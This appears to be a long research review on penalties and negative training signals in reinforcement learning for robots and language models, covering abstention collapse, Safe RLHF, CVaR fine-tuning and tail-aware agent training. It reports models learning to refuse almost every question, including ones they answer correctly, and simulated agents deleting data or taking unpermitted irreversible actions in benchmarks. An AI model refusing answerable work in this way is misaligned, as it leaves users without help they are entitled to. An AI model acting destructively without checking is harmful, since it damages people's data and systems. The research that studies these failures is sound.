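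Whether KARL's balance is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. For Llama, KARL's policy scores higher than the 1 / 0 / −1 policy only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 1.5 times the reward for a correct one. For Qwen the limit is about 0.75, so the 1 / 0 / −1 policy, which abstained on 83% of questions, scores higher under the rule it was trained on. Abstention also spread to other tasks, which is harder to defend. On a set of difficult reasoning problems, the Llama model trained with the penalty abstained 28% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 64% to 53%.

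GRPO also interferes with the threshold. Suppose a group contains four correct answers, three abstentions and one wrong answer. Raising the penalty from 1 to 9 changes the wrong answer's advantage only from −1.98 to −2.62, but it changes an abstention's from −0.54 to +0.20. The penalty still has some influence here, mostly through the abstentions, but it has none once abstention dominates. If seven attempts abstain and one answers, the answer gets +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. Training then favours answering whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right, even if the designer chose a penalty of 9 to require 90%.

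Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derive this result in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* and show that excessive abstention can also occur without GRPO's division. They used an algorithm that only subtracts a mean to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of factual questions hard enough that answering all of them would have lost points. On 500 separate questions that the model could answer well, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time.

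The model had learned to refuse in general, and its refusals spread from the hard questions to the easy ones. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the probability of answering the easy ones stayed at 1.000. Once the model refuses almost every time, training does little to reverse it, because the learning signal for the choice between answering and refusing is proportional to $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the probability of answering. This product is 0.25 at $P = 0.5$ but only about 0.001 at $P = 0.001$.

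The KL penalty towards the reference model doesn't prevent this, because its gradient shrinks by the same factor. The penalty for always refusing is also small. If the reference model answers a question with probability 0.88, the penalty is $\beta \ln(1/0.12)$, or about 0.11 at $\beta = 0.05$. By comparison, when a wrong answer is penalised by 9, answering a question the model has a 50% chance of getting right loses 4 on average. The training graph can also hide the problem, since the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero as the model stops answering. Developers need to plot the share of questions answered alongside the reward.

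A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, collapsed just as quickly in a single run. It answered almost nothing for roughly 6,000 steps and then recovered on most of the questions it could answer correctly. Che and colleagues built their training mixes to meet the conditions for collapse and restricted the choice to a single token at the start of the answer. A model that can hedge or refuse in free-form text may behave differently.

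Their alternative is to require an answer to every question in training, together with a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. The reward is $1-(Y-c)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the expected reward is highest when $c$ equals the probability that the answer is correct. After training, the system withholds any answer whose confidence is below a chosen threshold. Changing the threshold requires no retraining, and training never uses a penalty of 9.

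The confidence score can't be the only reward, because a model that is always wrong and reports zero confidence gets a perfect 1, while one that is right 40% of the time and reports 40% confidence averages 0.76. Che and colleagues therefore added a reward of 2 for correctness, which raises the second model's average to 1.56 and leaves the first at 1. With this method, the 1.5-billion-parameter model went from answering 47% of questions to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The confidence came from a small separate readout of the model's internal state. No one has tested whether the method works as well when the model has to state its confidence in words.

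## Risk-averse and constrained training of language models

A chatbot that refuses every request is harmless but useless. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the standard way to train on human ratings, combines helpfulness and safety in one preference score, so developers can't set a separate limit on harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) splits this into a helpfulness score and a safety score, then applies the multiplier method that engineers use for robots.

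### Separate labels for help and harm

Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rank answers separately by helpfulness and by harmlessness. For example, a detailed answer to a question about becoming a serial killer ranks higher on helpfulness but lower on harmlessness. The workers also marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They agreed with one another on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

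The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model, whose zero point is arbitrary. The harm rankings and the safe and unsafe labels trained the *cost model*. The labels fixed its zero point, so a positive cost predicts a harmful answer and a negative cost a safe one. A limit on cost requires a fixed zero because it would be meaningless on a scale that can shift.

The team then used PPO-Lagrangian to train the chatbot on signals from the reward model and the cost model, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small open model that follows instructions. After three rounds of labelling and training, the share of harmful answers on the team's test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also preferred the final model, Beaver-v3, for helpfulness, by 364 points on the Elo scale used in chess.

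That drop can't be attributed to the multiplier alone. From the second round on, researchers attacked the model and added the successful prompts to the training set. Some of the test prompts came from the same attacks.

Dai and colleagues better isolated the effect of the multiplier by comparing runs that used it with runs that used one of seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness, weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed safety, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the multiplier, as judged by GPT-4. The weights were widely spaced, so an untested one might work better, but testing each one takes another training run.

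The method limits only the average cost. Dai and colleagues first required every answer to have a cost of zero or less, then relaxed this constraint because reinforcement learning couldn't easily enforce it. Since costs can be negative, very safe answers can offset harmful ones. For example, nineteen answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 10 average −0.45, which satisfies a limit of zero. Assigning a cost of 1 to harmful answers and 0 to all others would prevent this, and the limit would then be the maximum allowed fraction of harmful answers.

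### Changes to the constraint

Later work has changed almost every part of Safe RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that it does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets the safety limit, and requires the limit to hold with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of a Lagrange multiplier that is adjusted during training.

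*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off while the model generates text, without changing its weights. It also describes the variants SafeDPO, which turns the constrained problem into supervised learning, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. *Safe RLHF-V* extends the approach to multimodal models.

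The Beaver models are documented examples of chatbots trained with a Lagrange multiplier, and Dai and colleagues released their data and training code. These are research models with seven billion parameters, so they don't show that companies use the method in their products. Dai and colleagues count Meta's Llama 2 among the systems whose developers set the weights on reward and cost by hand.

### Training on the worst responses

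Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, object to limits on average harm because good answers can offset bad ones. They train on CVaR instead, using a single reward model. Early in training, PPO uses every response in the batch. They then gradually drop the highest-scoring responses until only the worst fraction $\alpha$ remains. With $\alpha$ at 40%, PPO ends up using the 40 lowest-scoring responses in every 100. The gradual start follows Greenberg and colleagues' remedy for blindness to success.

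The main tests used GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters. In one task, it had to continue a film review in a positive tone, however negative the opening. On the most negative openings, the average sentiment score was −2.61 before training, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after the risk-averse version. Prediction of ordinary positive reviews became slightly worse, with perplexity (lower is better) rising from 44.3 to 47.4. Lowering $\alpha$ from 40% to 20% raised the reward a little and the perplexity further. The method also improved scores on the worst prompts in two tasks about toxic text, and in a single run on the larger GPT-J.

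These results are more about difficult prompts than about answers that turn out badly by chance. In a batch of mixed prompts, the lowest scores come mostly from the most hostile ones, and Chaudhary and colleagues also measured success on those prompts. A model could do well on this test and still give a terrible answer to one in a thousand ordinary requests.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies CVaR to each prompt separately, so the tail consists of the worst answers to the same request. It also makes $\alpha$ an input to the model, so users can choose a low value for medical advice and a high one for fiction without retraining.

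During training, the program draws a random $\alpha$ for each prompt, and a second network predicts the score that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ of answers from the rest. The model stores several sets of adjustments to some of its weights, and a small network converts $\alpha$ into a mixture of them. Writing the desired $\alpha$ into the prompt instead gave less reliable control. In tests on models of up to eight billion parameters, the single model nearly matched separate models, each trained for one risk level.

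Training on the tail also makes labelling errors more harmful. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies learning from human comparisons when an adversary has reversed some of them. CVaR can give a bad outcome up to $1/\alpha$ times its ordinary weight, so at $\alpha = 5\%$ an error about such an outcome can count 20 times as much. In the paper's bound on the learner's losses, the part due to reversed labels grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$, while the part due to ordinary sampling noise grows only with $\sqrt{1/\alpha}$. The proposed remedy gives less weight to comparisons where the reward estimate is still uncertain. The proofs assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which is much simpler than a language model's reward model.

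### Finding outputs too rare to sample

CVaR training can learn only from bad answers that the model actually produces. As training makes them rarer, the updates against them become rarer too. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second language model to look for them. Their method, RePULSe, aims the second model at the distribution

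$$\sigma(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\,e^{-\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi$ is the model being trained, $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ is positive. Suppose one answer in 1,000 scores 5 points below all the others. With $\beta = 1$, the exponential makes it 148 times as heavy, so it accounts for about 13% of the new distribution. The program then lowers the main model's probability of producing the answers found this way, alongside ordinary training on the reward.

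In a small demonstration, a model continued the words "This man is a" with at most two tokens, which made it possible to calculate the exact probability of a swear word. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced that probability quickly and then almost stopped, while RePULSe kept reducing it without sacrificing average reward.

Larger tests used models with 135 million and one billion parameters and a mix of ordinary and hostile prompts. Among settings with few bad outputs, RePULSe gave a better combination of average reward and safety than the alternatives. Each RePULSe step needs two sets of samples, so the comparison allowed it only half as many updates to the main model. Having fewer updates mattered little under strong KL penalties because training had nearly converged. With weaker penalties, the ordinary methods were still improving, and their extra updates made them perform much better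 than RePULSe.

Zhao and colleagues expect the search to become harder when the starting model rarely misbehaves, because the second model has few examples to learn from. They also warn that a capable second model would be dangerous if someone stole it, since its training rewards harmful output.

### Risk measures for hard problems

*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses similar mathematics for a purpose unrelated to harm. Its lower tail consists of math problems that the model usually gets wrong, including those where every answer in a group is wrong and GRPO gets no learning signal from them.

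A single answer scores 1 or 0, so the distribution of scores has almost no tail. Ren and colleagues therefore group answers to five different problems into a *bundle* and add up their scores. Bundles below a low quantile get extra weight, and bundles above a high quantile get no weight. In the published formula, no bundle has a positive advantage. If the quantiles are at scores of 2 and 4, a bundle with four or five right answers gets 0, one with three gets −1, and one with a single right answer gets −3 or lower. All five answers share the bundle's advantage, so the update makes a correct answer in a low-scoring bundle less likely.

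On six sets of difficult mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 46.7% with RiskPO, 43.9% with DAPO and 40.4% with GRPO. Part of the lead over DAPO comes from the two AIME competitions, each with 30 problems, where RiskPO solved one more problem in one and two more in the other. Without bundling, RiskPO's accuracy on the MATH problems dropped from 56.2% to 53.6%.

For problems whose answers are simply right or wrong, a risk measure changes only how much training effort each one receives. Like the size of a penalty, it doesn't change which behaviour is best. The best behaviour can change when a request allows a third outcome.

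### Ordinary requests with a hidden hazard

That third outcome arises when a language model works as an agent, with tools that can delete files or change records. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that are usually harmless but occasionally carry a hidden danger. In one task, a retailer asks the agent to delete three old pricing tables. Nine times out of ten this is fine. In the remaining cases, staff have entered 1,126 prices that exist only in those tables, and the agent can find this out only by checking the tables before deleting them.

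Their benchmark, SafeTask, has 1,295 simulated tasks of this kind, with 377 reserved for testing. On average, 12.4% of episodes contain a hazard. The agent earns up to 1 for finishing the job and loses a little for each tool call and each check. If it causes a catastrophe, a penalty, typically 0.7, replaces the whole reward.

Dong and colleagues kept a task only if acting directly earned 0.03 to 0.30 more on average than the best safe approach, so a learner that maximises average reward should skip the check. They regard the preference for checking as the user's aversion to rare losses, and average reward does not account for that aversion. The setup is the same as in the safe-or-risky example, with the penalty deliberately set below the break-even value.

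Their training method, Tail-Aware Post-training (TAP), first standardises the rewards within each group, as GRPO does. It then applies an exponential weight to the standardised rewards $z_i$:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\beta z_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta z_j}}, \qquad A_i = 1 - G w_i$$

Here $G$ is the number of attempts in the group and $\beta$ is −2. The weights are those of the entropic risk measure. The order of the two steps matters because, if $\beta$ were applied to raw rewards, its effect would be proportional to their spread. Risk aversion would then weaken as a model's attempts at a task became more alike and the spread shrank.

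For example, a group of eight attempts at one request might consist of five direct attempts and three cautious ones. Four of the direct attempts succeed and one fails, while all three cautious attempts succeed after a check that uses extra resources.

| Attempt | Number | Reward | GRPO advantage | TAP advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct, failed | 1 | −10 | −2.64 | −6.87 |
| Cautious, succeeded | 3 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.980 |
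| Direct, succeeded | 4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.982 |

GRPO reinforces a direct success 16% more than a cautious one. Under TAP the difference is 0.2%, so caution is hardly at a disadvantage, and the failure discourages acting directly.

This holds only for groups that contain a failure. If the failed attempt had succeeded, each cautious attempt would get −1.29 under GRPO and −1.60 under TAP, because the rewards would differ only by the amount deducted for the check. If every group were like one of these two, training would favor caution on balance once 79% of groups contained a failure under GRPO, or 62% under TAP.

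TAP therefore needs groups large enough to include rare failures. Dong and colleagues used 32 attempts per request. If half the attempts are direct and 8% of direct attempts fail, about 74% of groups of 32 contain a failure, compared with 28% of groups of eight.

### Results on three models

Dong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-4B. *Lagrangian GRPO*, which Girgis and colleagues introduced in 2026, adds a limit on the harm rate and a multiplier to enforce it. The "cautious prompt" row shows untrained models with an added instruction to check before changing or deleting data. "Harm" is the percentage of hazardous episodes in which the agent caused damage, and "done" is the percentage of safe episodes in which it finished the job.

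| SafeTask | Qwen harm | Qwen done | OLMo harm | OLMo done | Gemma harm | Gemma done |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 91.6 | 96.7 | 84.8 | 88.2 | 78.9 | 95.9 |
| Cautious prompt | 85.5 | 96.2 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 70.5 | 97.2 |
| GRPO | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| GRPO, penalty × 4 | 98.6 | 99.5 | 98.0 | 98.3 | 99.3 | 99.1 |
| GRPO, penalty × 8 | 94.3 | 99.4 | 94.8 | 96.8 | 95.9 | 96.0 |
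| Lagrangian GRPO | 99.1 | 99.4 | 97.2 | 97.8 | 96.8 | 95.8 |
| TAP | 66.5 | 99.0 | 81.6 | 94.1 | 56.9 | 94.8 |

GRPO made every model more dangerous, as expected from the reward design. TAP made every model safer than it was before training, and Qwen and Gemma much safer. For OLMo, the added instruction without any training reduced harm slightly more than TAP did, but the model finished fewer jobs.

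In an adapted version of CAPE-Bench, an outside benchmark, the hidden fact decides whether the agent has permission to act. TAP cut harm from 31.2% to zero for Qwen, from 34.4% to 27.9% for OLMo and from 50.6% to 25.4% for Gemma. GRPO raised harm to at least 86% for all three. In simulated customer service for a shop, where customers sometimes changed their minds, harm by Qwen fell from 51.2% to 3.1%.

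### Why larger penalties failed

Multiplying the penalties by 4 or 8 barely helped. Most hazardous episodes still ended in harm, and where the harm rate fell, Dong and colleagues found that the agent wasn't checking more often.

Dong and colleagues argue that the objective itself has to change, but their test shows only that GRPO doesn't learn to check when the penalty is made eight times larger. In a task with a penalty of 0.7 and an 8% chance of catastrophe, that increase lowers the average reward for acting directly by about 0.39. The benchmark allows a direct approach to be at most 0.30 better than a safe one, so a learner that maximised the average reward would check. GRPO doesn't learn this because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the increase. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a larger penalty could work on raw rewards. The most informative missing baseline is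 therefore Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, with a penalty large enough to make checking better on average.

Lagrangian GRPO's poor results are also hard to generalise from. If the multiplier acts on rewards before the division, its effect cancels in the same way. The multiplier also had little time to rise, since training lasted 40 steps on SafeTask and 20 on CAPE-Bench.

TAP also divides by the standard deviation, so it is almost as insensitive to the size of a large penalty. The designer sets the level of caution through $\beta$, which stays the same whether the worst outcome is losing a file or losing a whole company. In a test on US investment returns from 1927 to 2025, a policy trained with GRPO learned to hold shares, which earned an average of 12.2% a year, while one trained with TAP learned to hold Treasury bills, which earned 3.3%. Someone saving for a distant retirement might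 reasonably prefer the shares.

### The harm that remained

After TAP, Qwen still caused damage in two thirds of hazardous SafeTask episodes. Across all episodes, including safe ones, it did so in about one in twelve, compared with one in nine before training. If a company ran the same request 16 times, the chance of at least one harmful run would be about 60%. An agent with this record still needs backups and a separate check on irreversible actions.

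TAP improved safety but left some useful work undone. On CAPE-Bench, OLMo finished 74.6% of jobs after TAP, compared with 84.6% after GRPO. The models mostly kept their general skills, but Gemma became worse at recognising when none of the available tools fitted a request. Its accuracy on one such test fell from 51% to 38%, even though TAP is meant to prevent needless actions.

The largest of these models has eight billion parameters, and most results come from a single training run. Another language model wrote the SafeTask hazards to fit a template, and for Qwen and Gemma each request ended with an instruction to use as few tool calls as possible. Real requests don't usually discourage checking so directly, and real hazards may leave clues or take forms that no template covers. For CAPE-Bench, the team kept only the types of task in which the untrained model already took the careful route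 at least occasionally. TAP has no cautious attempts to reinforce if a model never checks.

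## How common large negative signals are

The penalty is 0.7 for a catastrophe in SafeTask and 200 for a fall by the H1 humanoid. These numbers are on unrelated scales, so they don't show which failure weighs more in training. Counting large penalties across robots, cars, games and language models therefore requires a common measure. At least four candidates exist, and they rank the same penalties differently.

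### Four ways to measure a penalty

The size of a penalty can be measured in four ways. Reward tables list its raw weight, which means little by itself. Dividing the penalty by the reward for one good step gives the number of good steps needed to offset a failure. Dividing it by the return of a good episode gives the fraction of that return that one failure cancels. The fourth measure is the size of the signal that reaches the network after clipping, scaling and normalisation.

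| Measure | Fall by the H1 humanoid |
| --- | --- |
| Raw weight | 200 |
| Good steps | 100 |
| Good episodes | 0.1 |
| Signal after standardising | At most 7.8 standard deviations |

The last figure comes from Arm's published early training log, in which about one step in 61 was a fall. If the program standardises the advantages within each batch, as PPO implementations often do, an event that frequent can be at most 7.8 standard deviations below the mean. Raising the weight to 2,000 wouldn't change that limit. Arm's settings also cap the length of each gradient at 1, which restricts how far one batch can move the network.

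The car that learned to cross an intersection had a collision penalty of 10, but a successful crossing returned 0.8, so one collision cancelled the return from more than 12 successes. Although the robot's penalty is 20 times larger in absolute terms, the car's is 125 times larger relative to the return from a good episode.

Within a single reward table, too, the penalty with the larger weight can subtract less reward. The H1 recipe gives a weight of 1 to the penalty for pushing an ankle past its limits and 0.25 to the penalty for sliding feet. In Arm's log, the sliding penalty subtracted 0.24 per episode and the ankle penalty subtracted 0.02, because the feet slid far more than the ankles overshot.

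A penalty with a weight below 1 can cancel all of a robot's positive reward. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) uses four reward terms for its humanoid and no penalty for falling. The humanoid can receive up to 2.3 per step for following commands, but the penalty for rocking is 0.6 times the square of the rocking speed, so rocking at 2 radians per second subtracts 2.4.

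Both ratios depend on where the designer set the zero point of the reward. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (Tomasik, 2014) mentions a pole-balancing task in which the reward is 0 until the pole falls and then −1. A good step and a perfect episode both earn 0, so neither ratio is defined. For tasks like this, the designer has to compare the penalty with the difference in return between success and failure.

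Some recipes also change penalties in ways that aren't apparent from the reward weights. *SSR* (2026) trains a humanoid with separate critics for groups of rewards, then weights the locomotion advantages by 1, the foothold advantages by 0.25 and the style advantages by 0.2. *Hold My Beer* (2025), which trains a humanoid to walk gently, multiplies negative rewards by an adjustable factor and leaves positive ones unchanged. This lets the policy learn the task before the penalties smooth its movements. With a factor of 0.1, its largest termination penalty, 500, would count as 50.

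Two more details in Isaac Lab's code make it easy to misjudge a penalty's size from its weight. The joint-speed penalty counts at most 1 radian per second of excess speed on each joint, "to avoid huge penalties". One optional termination penalty counts every failure condition that applies, so a robot that meets two at once loses twice the listed weight.

### Penalties from four fields

A penalty's raw weight is a poor guide to its size relative to the reward for a good step. *CLOT* (2026), a system for controlling a humanoid remotely, gives early termination a weight of 200, the same as the H1. But its rewards for tracking and for staying within the joint limits add up to 10.5 per step, compared with 2 for the H1, so the penalty equals about 19 good steps. This leaves out a reward with a weight of 160 for time that the feet spend in the air. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) uses a weight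 of 1,000 for one of its legged robots, which equals about 87 good steps.

At the other end, *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a termination weight of 10. A joint past its position limit also incurs a penalty of 10 on every step, so a single step with one overextended knee is penalized as much as ending the episode.

The table compares these recipes with systems from earlier sections. The step ratios assume that every counted reward is at its maximum and that the program scales all terms equally. "None" means that ordinary steps earn no positive reward, and a dash marks a missing value.

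| System and event | Raw penalty | In good steps | In good episodes | Processing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H1 humanoid, fall | 200 | 100 | 0.1 | Time step reduces it to 4 |
| *CLOT* humanoid, early termination | 200 | 19 | – | – |
| *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* robot, termination | 1,000 | 87 | – | – |
| *Hold My Beer* humanoid, termination | 500 or 100, by body group | – | – | Extra factor on negative rewards |
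| Miniature humanoid, termination | 10 | 2 | – | – |
| Swift drone, crash | 5 | 25 | – | – |
| CIRL car, hitting a vehicle at 60 km/h | 100 | 1.7 | – | – |
| Intersection car, collision | 10 | None | 12.5 | – |
| Gigaflow car, crash at 10 m/s | 4 | – | 4, for a one-goal trip | Filter drops about 80% of steps |
| AlphaZero, loss | 1 | None | 1 | – |
| OpenAI Five, death | 1 | – | 0.2, counting only the win reward | Opponents' average subtracted |
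| DQN on Atari, losing points | Varies by game | – | – | Clipped to 1 |
| SafeTask agent under GRPO, catastrophe | 0.7 | None | 0.7 | At most 5.6 standard deviations in a group of 32 |
| Olmo 3, wrong maths answer | 0 | None | 0 | 0.875 below the mean if it is the only error in eight |

Five of the 14 raw penalties are 100 or more, and four of those are for humanoids or other legged robots. Only two penalties, both for car crashes, are clearly larger than the reward for a complete success. The robots' large penalty weights look less severe once the other rewards are put on the same scale.

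These 14 rows are not a random sample, so the proportions don't generalize to the whole field. The review of CARLA driving studies is closer to a census, but it counts terms without giving their weights. The ratios also leave out the future reward lost when failure ends an episode. For several of the robots, that loss is at least as large as the penalty.

Many game and web tasks have modest penalties because their designers bound the final score. The Farama Foundation's *Reward* documents MiniWoB, a set of simulated web tasks that give a reward of 0 during each episode and between −1 and 1 at the end. Tomasik lists an older shooting game where a computer-controlled character lost 1 for dying and 0.000002 for a wound. The penalty for dying is a small number, but it equals the penalty for half a million wounds.

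### How often the penalty arrives

A large penalty may be common at the start of training and rare by the end. In Arm's setup, 4,096 simulated robots each take 24 steps per round, or 98,304 steps per round altogether. At the stage of training shown in the log, the robots fell about 1,600 times per round. The computer simulated 66,000 steps a second, so it recorded more than 1,000 falls a second.

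Arm says most of the robots are walking steadily by round 1,350, but gives no fall rate. If there were one fall per 10,000 steps, or about one in every ten full-length episodes, each round would have about ten falls, and the average loss from falling would drop from 4 per episode to 0.4.

Small penalties add up over the longer episodes. At the rate in the early log, the penalty for sliding feet would total 3.9 over a full episode. Even if training reduced sliding by 80%, the total would be nearly 0.8, twice the average penalty for falls, although the sliding term has a weight of 0.25 and the fall term has a weight of 200.

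Standardising has the opposite effect, because each fall can produce a stronger signal as falls become rarer. The limit on the signal rises from 7.8 standard deviations when one step in 61 is a fall to 100 when one step in 10,000 is. The gradient cap and PPO's clipping still restrict the update.

A reviewer should ask how often a penalty occurred in each stage of training, as well as its weight, to judge how much it matters. Published reward tables rarely make this easy because they list settings such as weights, not training results. The final policy's failure rate isn't enough, because it leaves out failures during training. Gigaflow's cars rarely crashed after training, but they had to experience crashes and near misses to learn to avoid them.

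### Negative rewards and negative advantages

Anyone who counts negative training signals has to decide whether to count rewards or advantages. The two can have opposite signs.

Making every reward positive doesn't prevent negative updates if the training method subtracts the group's average reward. For example, if four answers to a prompt score 10, 11, 12 and 13, subtracting their mean leaves −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and training makes the first two answers less likely. This happens in every group unless all the scores are equal.

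Under GRPO, negative advantages are common but small when a model mostly fails, and rare but large when it mostly succeeds.

An action can also have a negative reward but a positive advantage. Tomasik describes a simulated mouse in a maze that receives −0.1 for each ordinary move, −1 for bumping into a wall and 1 for reaching the goal. Suppose the critic predicts an undiscounted return of 0.1, which corresponds to reaching the goal in ten moves. The mouse then makes an ordinary move that leaves it five moves from the goal, where the predicted return is 0.6. The move's reward is −0.1, but its advantage is $-0.1 + 0.6 - 0.1 = 0.4$, so training makes the move more likely.

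A large penalty can produce only a small negative signal when it arrives if the critic has already predicted most of it. When the H1 is already toppling, a good critic might predict a return of −3.8. The fall gives a reward of −4 and ends the episode, so the prediction error on that step is only −0.2. Most of the negative signal comes earlier, when the robot loses its balance. A reward log would therefore show a single penalty of −4, even though the advantages could be moderately negative over several preceding steps.

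The experiment that trained language models only on wrong answers was unusual because every update came from a negative reward. GRPO produces both positive and negative advantages whatever reward values the designer picks, so negative advantages are close to universal in current training. Only some designers choose to use large negative rewards.

### How widespread the specialised methods are

Most publicly documented robot training code discourages failure with a fixed weight in the reward. Isaac Lab's *omni.isaac.lab.managers* describes a reward manager that multiplies each term by its weight and sums the results, and the H1 recipe uses this with ordinary PPO. LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config* sets the termination weight to zero by default, so a designer who wants an explicit fall penalty has to add one.

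Robot designers are also trying to use fewer reward terms. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) notes that reward functions for humanoids often have 20 or more terms, and uses far fewer because a smaller set is quicker to tune. A reward function simplified this way still sets the trade-off between failure and success with fixed weights.

The general-purpose libraries include specialised algorithms, but a designer has to select them. Stable-Baselines3 keeps its distributional algorithms, QR-DQN and TQC, in an add-on package. RLlib's version of DQN predicts a single value unless the user asks for a distribution. OmniSafe is a separate library for constrained methods.

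For language models, Ding describes four built-in reward managers in verl: a plain one, one that penalizes overlong answers, one that handles limits on simultaneous requests, and one that runs the scoring in a separate process. None applies a cost budget or a risk measure. This is weak evidence about the library as a whole, because a developer could add either one at the stage that computes advantages.

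Surveys of real deployments don't establish how common large negative signals are. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2024) sorts systems into six levels, from level 0 for simulation only to level 5 for commercial products, and *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) uses a similar scale. These levels describe where a method has worked, but not what objective its designers used. The 2024 survey also relied only on reported experiments, and many papers described a single real-world trial.

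Much of the evidence for specialised methods is at the low end of that scale. The CVaR results on walking robots came from simulators, which are level 0. The robot arm that fitted gears under a force limit and the wheeled robot that avoided obstacles with a distributional critic would probably count as level 1, which means limited laboratory tests.

Sony added Gran Turismo Sophy to the retail version of *Gran Turismo 7* in 2023. It is probably the clearest commercial product of research on distributional critics. The published version maximised average return, so it isn't an example of risk-averse training in a product.

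Fixed penalties are probably by far the most common, followed by distributional critics, which designers adopt mainly for higher scores. Cost limits probably come third. They are well established in safety research and appear in some work on real robots. CVaR looks rarest. The evidence supports this order only loosely and isn't enough to estimate percentages.

Commercial systems could contradict this conclusion without outsiders knowing. Outsiders usually can't see a system's reward weights, time step, normalisation or failure counts, and may not know whether the company used reinforcement learning at all. A public statement that a robot "learned safely" could describe a penalty, a cost limit or a hand-written filter. The audit of reward functions found that even published driving research often leaves out some of these details.

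The answer also depends on whether one counts papers or training updates. A survey of papers gives a student's pole-balancing project the same weight as a commercial training run with billions of times more updates. Most of the world's negative training signals may come from a few undisclosed systems, in which case a count of published recipes would be a poor measure of how common those signals are.

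### Could a negative signal be aversive?

Some authors care about this count because they think training signals might be unpleasant for the system being trained. Tomasik argues that present-day learning agents deserve a very small but nonzero amount of moral consideration, since their learning resembles that of animals and consciousness may come in degrees. Borrowing from the rules for animal research, he suggests using fewer such agents and replacing punishments with rewards. But he doubts that the sign of the reward separates pleasure from pain. If an agent has a fixed lifetime, adding a large enough constant to every reward makes them all positive without changing the agent's best behaviour, so an agent that cried for help when injured would still do so.

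The sign does affect behaviour when an agent can end its own episode, as with the robot that stepped off the ledge. Tomasik considers defining negative experiences on this basis, as those an agent would rather not have at all. He finds this unconvincing because pain and pleasure would still feel different to a person who knew exactly when they would die. He prefers to distinguish seeking from avoiding, but concedes that the distinction is often unclear. For example, the pole-balancing program could be seeking an upright pole or avoiding a fallen one.

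Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, look to prediction error instead. They call an agent happy when an outcome is better than its critic predicted and unhappy when it is worse:

$$r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

Once the critic has adjusted, adding a constant to every reward leaves this quantity unchanged, and multiplying the rewards by a positive number preserves its sign. Oddly, an agent that knows its environment perfectly has an average happiness of zero, however many penalties it receives. Daswani and Leike set aside whether any of this is conscious and accept that the size of the error can't be compared between agents. Tomasik instead associates pleasure with the reward itself and prediction error with learning.

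Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, raises a more basic problem. In a common form of training, the network processes an input, produces an action and only then gets a reward, which changes its weights. The reward comes too late to affect how the network processed that input. If a feeling about the input would have to arise during processing, the reward can't make the network feel good or bad about it. Butlin notes exceptions, such as networks that receive their past rewards as part of a later input. He also thinks a system might evaluate things as good or bad after reinforcement learning has stopped, as AlphaGo's value network does with board positions during play.

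Other authors start from different evidence. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) summarises Moret's argument that training such as RLHF could harm a system by conflicting with its goals. This argument applies whether or not the rewards are negative. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) looks for welfare-like states in a model's behaviour and internal activity. It cites an experiment by Berg and Kaiser in which adding a positive or negative signal to a model's hidden states shifted its later choices in proportion to the signal's strength.

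A reward's sign can show whether ending an episode early increases total reward, and its size relative to other rewards can show which trade-offs training encourages. Neither can establish that a system feels anything. A penalty of 200 isn't evidence of more suffering than a penalty of 1, because dividing every reward by 200 would leave the best policy unchanged. Negative advantages can't be used to count bad experiences either, because subtracting an average produces them even when every outcome is good.
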